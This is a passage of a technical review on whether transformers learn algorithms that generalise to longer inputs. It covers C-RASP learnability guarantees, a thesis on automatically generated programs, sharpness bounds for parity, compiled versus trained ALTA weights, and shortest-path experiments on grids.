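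For a certain class of functions, this learner gives correct answers on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough, though the theorem does not specify how large. The class includes every function that a program in the language C-RASP can compute, provided the program uses positions only to look at nearby tokens or to follow a repeating pattern.

Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Of the 17 simple formal languages they tested, 13 have a suitable C-RASP program and four provably have none. The models generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages with a program and failed on the other four. The agreement is impressive, but the researchers chose training settings that worked at lengths of up to 100, so models trained with other settings might have done worse on the 13.

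The theory also has a consequence for graphs that Huang and colleagues don't discuss. They prove that for any function in their class, a summary of the first half of the input is enough to process the second half, and that its size grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Suppose the first half lists the neighbours of vertex 1, the second half names a vertex v, and the task is to decide whether v is in the list. With n possible neighbours there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so the summary needs n bits. If vertex names are spelled out in a fixed alphabet, even this single lookup is therefore outside the class.

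Most of the trained graph models use a separate token for each vertex, so their alphabet grows with the graph and this argument doesn't apply. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has become the standard formalism for this kind of question, and guarantees of this type can also cover growing vocabularies. These guarantees still assume an idealised learner.

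### A test on generated programs

People chose all these tasks and may have favoured ones that fit the prediction. Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, generated programs automatically instead, and kept only the shortest of those with the same outputs. This left 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, and Cheng trained six-layer models on 137 of them.

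The models were almost perfect on short strings and almost always wrong on longer ones. (The thesis gives the training lengths as 21 to 30, but its results suggest they were 1 to 20.) Cheng concludes that the conjecture does not hold beyond carefully chosen tasks.

Part of the failure was that models didn't stop at the right point. In one version of the most-frequent-symbol task, the model had to repeat the answer once for every input symbol. Accuracy at lengths of 91 to 100 was zero, but it rose to 90% when Cheng cut the output to the right length. The same correction barely helped on the generated tasks, except for a group with very repetitive outputs.

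A more serious problem for the thesis is that the programs do not match the training task. The conjecture requires a short program for predicting the next token, but Cheng's programs turn a whole input string into an output string of the same length, which the model has to write one symbol at a time. To write the 37th symbol, it may first have to find the 37th symbol of the input. This makes copying strings of two symbols hard in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and Cheng's simplest program, which returns its input unchanged, is exactly that task. The "select" operation in Cheng's code can also look at later positions, which RASP-L forbids. The failures are therefore compatible with the conjecture, but they show that a short program for the overall transformation is not enough, and a hand-built graph algorithm is usually such a program.

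### Which kind of simplicity

Abbe and colleagues don't expect a short RASP program to make a task easy to learn. They think a small transformer might find the program by chance, but a large one with random weights would mix many computations together until one of them began to reduce the loss.

Program length is only one measure of simplicity. Wang and colleagues' search has few nonzero weights, but many heads and large attention scores. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's program uses the same weights for graphs of many sizes, but its attention scores are far larger. Ye and colleagues' construction, which computes matrix powers, needs neither many heads nor large weights, and trained models came close to it under suitable conditions.

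Weights can also be simple in the sense that small changes to them barely affect the loss. Gradient descent is less likely to find and stay in a sharp region, where a small change to the weights greatly increases the loss.

The same handwritten search algorithm can be sharp or robust, depending on the function applied to its Reach entries. Suppose an error in one value weight puts 0.01 into a Reach entry that should be 0. With the constant c at 280, the squashing function turns this into 0.89, so the search wrongly marks a vertex as reached. The flat rounding function with a lower cut-off of 1/45, described earlier for 15 vertices, would turn it back into 0. Both versions have the same number of layers and heads and follow the same steps. Wang and colleagues' perturbation test doesn't measure this kind of robustness, because it replaced a whole matrix and then retrained the model.

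### Parity and sharp solutions

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that some functions have only sharp solutions. Its main example, parity, has a simple RASP program and hand-built weights, yet transformers have great difficulty learning it for long inputs.

The proof uses average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. For n bits it is n for parity, because every flip changes the answer. It is about √n for majority (whether there are more 1s than 0s), and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in a model's output after a tiny random change to its weights. For a transformer with outputs of 1 and −1, and for very long inputs, they prove that

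sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / n,

apart from a term that is negligible in wide models. For parity the right-hand side is 1, however tiny the change to the weights. For majority it shrinks to zero.

Attention causes the problem because it averages over tokens, so with bounded weights, flipping one input bit changes its output by only about 1/n. The transformer's normalisation has to magnify this difference enormously to change the answer, and a slight change to the weights disrupts the magnification.

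In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but hardly changed for the other functions. Models that learned parity on 25 bits became much sharper when their loss dropped. When models wrote out the running parity, each step depended on only a few bits, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

Whether this carries over to graph distance depends on the graphs. The theorem averages uniformly over all bit strings. If the bits are the entries of an adjacency matrix, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability ½. In such a graph with 15 vertices, the distance from vertex 1 to vertex 2 is 1 or 2 in about 98.8% of cases. Adding or removing the edge between them always changes the distance, but changing any other edge rarely does. As the graph grows, the average sensitivity approaches 1, the same as for the first-bit function, so the theorem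 gives no reason to expect sharp solutions.

Long chains are very different, because adding or removing any edge changes the distance between the ends, just as flipping any bit changes parity. In a chain of 15 vertices, removing any of the 14 edges disconnects the ends, and adding any of the 91 missing edges creates a shorter path. But a few highly sensitive inputs are not enough for the theorem to apply. Majority has them too, when the numbers of 0s and 1s are almost equal, and transformers learn it well. The theorem also concerns fixed transformers on ever longer inputs, while the handwritten search grows with the graph and uses large attention scores to pick out individual tokens. The search's sharpness comes mostly from the choice of rounding function, so we can infer little from it about other ways of computing distances.

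### Compiled weights against trained weights

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) test more directly whether training finds a solution that exists. They use ALTA, a language and compiler like RASP and Tracr, except that it allows loops by reusing the same layer. An ALTA program specifies the feed-forward part as a list of rules, such as "if the token on the left has finished and its parity is 1, flip this token's parity".

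They wrote three programs for parity. Two of them pass a running result from token to token, one token per layer. The third counts the 1s with a single attention head and then looks up whether the count is odd. All three are correct when compiled. Shaw and colleagues then removed every part of each program that inputs of up to 20 bits never used, and tested what was left on 21 to 40 bits:

| Program | Layers for N bits | Result after removing unused parts |
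|---|---|---|
| Running result, using relative positions | about N | Works at every length |
| Running result, using absolute positions | about N | Fails beyond 20 bits |
| Count, then look up | 1 | Fails if there are more than 20 ones |

The second program fails because nothing defines the later positions, and the third because it has no rule for a count of 21.

Next, they trained the feed-forward part to reproduce every step of a program on the short inputs, and took the remaining weights from the compiler. The results matched the table. So gradient descent learned the general solution from short examples when it was trained on the steps, although it didn't have to find the attention pattern.

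With ordinary training on the answers, all the variants that Shaw and colleagues tried behaved like the counting program, including models with enough layers for the running result. They handled somewhat longer strings but failed when there were more 1s than in training. Training favoured the program with the fewest layers rather than the one with the fewest rules, since the reduced counting program has 31 rules and the general one has seven. Trained models also generalised poorly on SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, even with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. A compiled program solved all of SCAN with up to 512 layers.

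A similar preference on graphs would favour doubling the distance covered in each layer over advancing one edge per layer. Saparov and colleagues' merging models fit this pattern, but Brinkmann and colleagues' model mostly climbed trees one edge at a time.

Shaw and colleagues also use a training objective that rewards correct steps and penalises large weights. They prove that the compiled feed-forward weights are a strict local optimum, with respect to changing one weight at a time, exactly when fitting the training data requires every rule and every condition in each rule. In the handwritten search, for example, head j is useful only when vertex j has an edge. If vertex 15 were isolated in every training graph, keeping the weights that find routes through it would not improve the fit to the data.

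### New maps and longer paths

A simple search algorithm should work equally well on a new map and on a longer path. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* tests the two separately. It trains eight-layer transformers from scratch on grids with some edges blocked. The models first learned the grids, including the test grids, from random walks. They then learned shortest paths on one grid of 50 by 40 vertices. Each question gave only a start and an end, so the model had to have learned the map already, and the answer was a list of moves north, south, east or west.

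The models found shortest paths more than 90% of the time on grids where they had seen none, as long as the paths were no longer than those in training. They had therefore learned a rule that they could apply to another memorised map. Accuracy fell sharply on longer paths, even on the training grid.

To find out why, the researchers split each long path into two halves that were short enough to be familiar and asked about them separately:

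| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves became only slightly harder. Most of the decline came from paths where the model could solve both halves but not the whole. If the last row had stayed at 81.1%, accuracy on the longest paths would have been about 71%.

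The paper calls this recursive instability. A constant risk of error at each move would also make longer paths less accurate, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If typical paths in the two groups have 25 and 35 moves, the risk per move rises from about 1.0% to 1.8%. The model had already seen long sequences, because the random walks in the first stage of training were much longer than these paths. Perhaps it had more trouble choosing a direction when the target was far away, which asking about each half separately would not reveal.

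The choice of training data greatly affected how well models did on new maps. With a small, fixed number of examples, models reached 94% when every example was a different question, but 82% when each question came with 32 different shortest paths. The examples also needed to include many of the grid's vertices, because more combinations of the same few could not make up for leaving others out.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for a correct shortest path, didn't raise the limit on new maps or longer paths. It made long training more stable, whereas continued training on example answers soon led to overfitting. Generating ten answers and choosing the shortest improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell as paths became longer.

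A small change to the training data helped much more. Adding paths of 32 or 34 moves, as about 1% of the data, raised accuracy on paths of 30 moves to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 moves made little difference even when they were 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 moves made the results worse. Eight layers were therefore enough for most paths of 30 moves, but training found suitable weights only when the data included paths of about that length.
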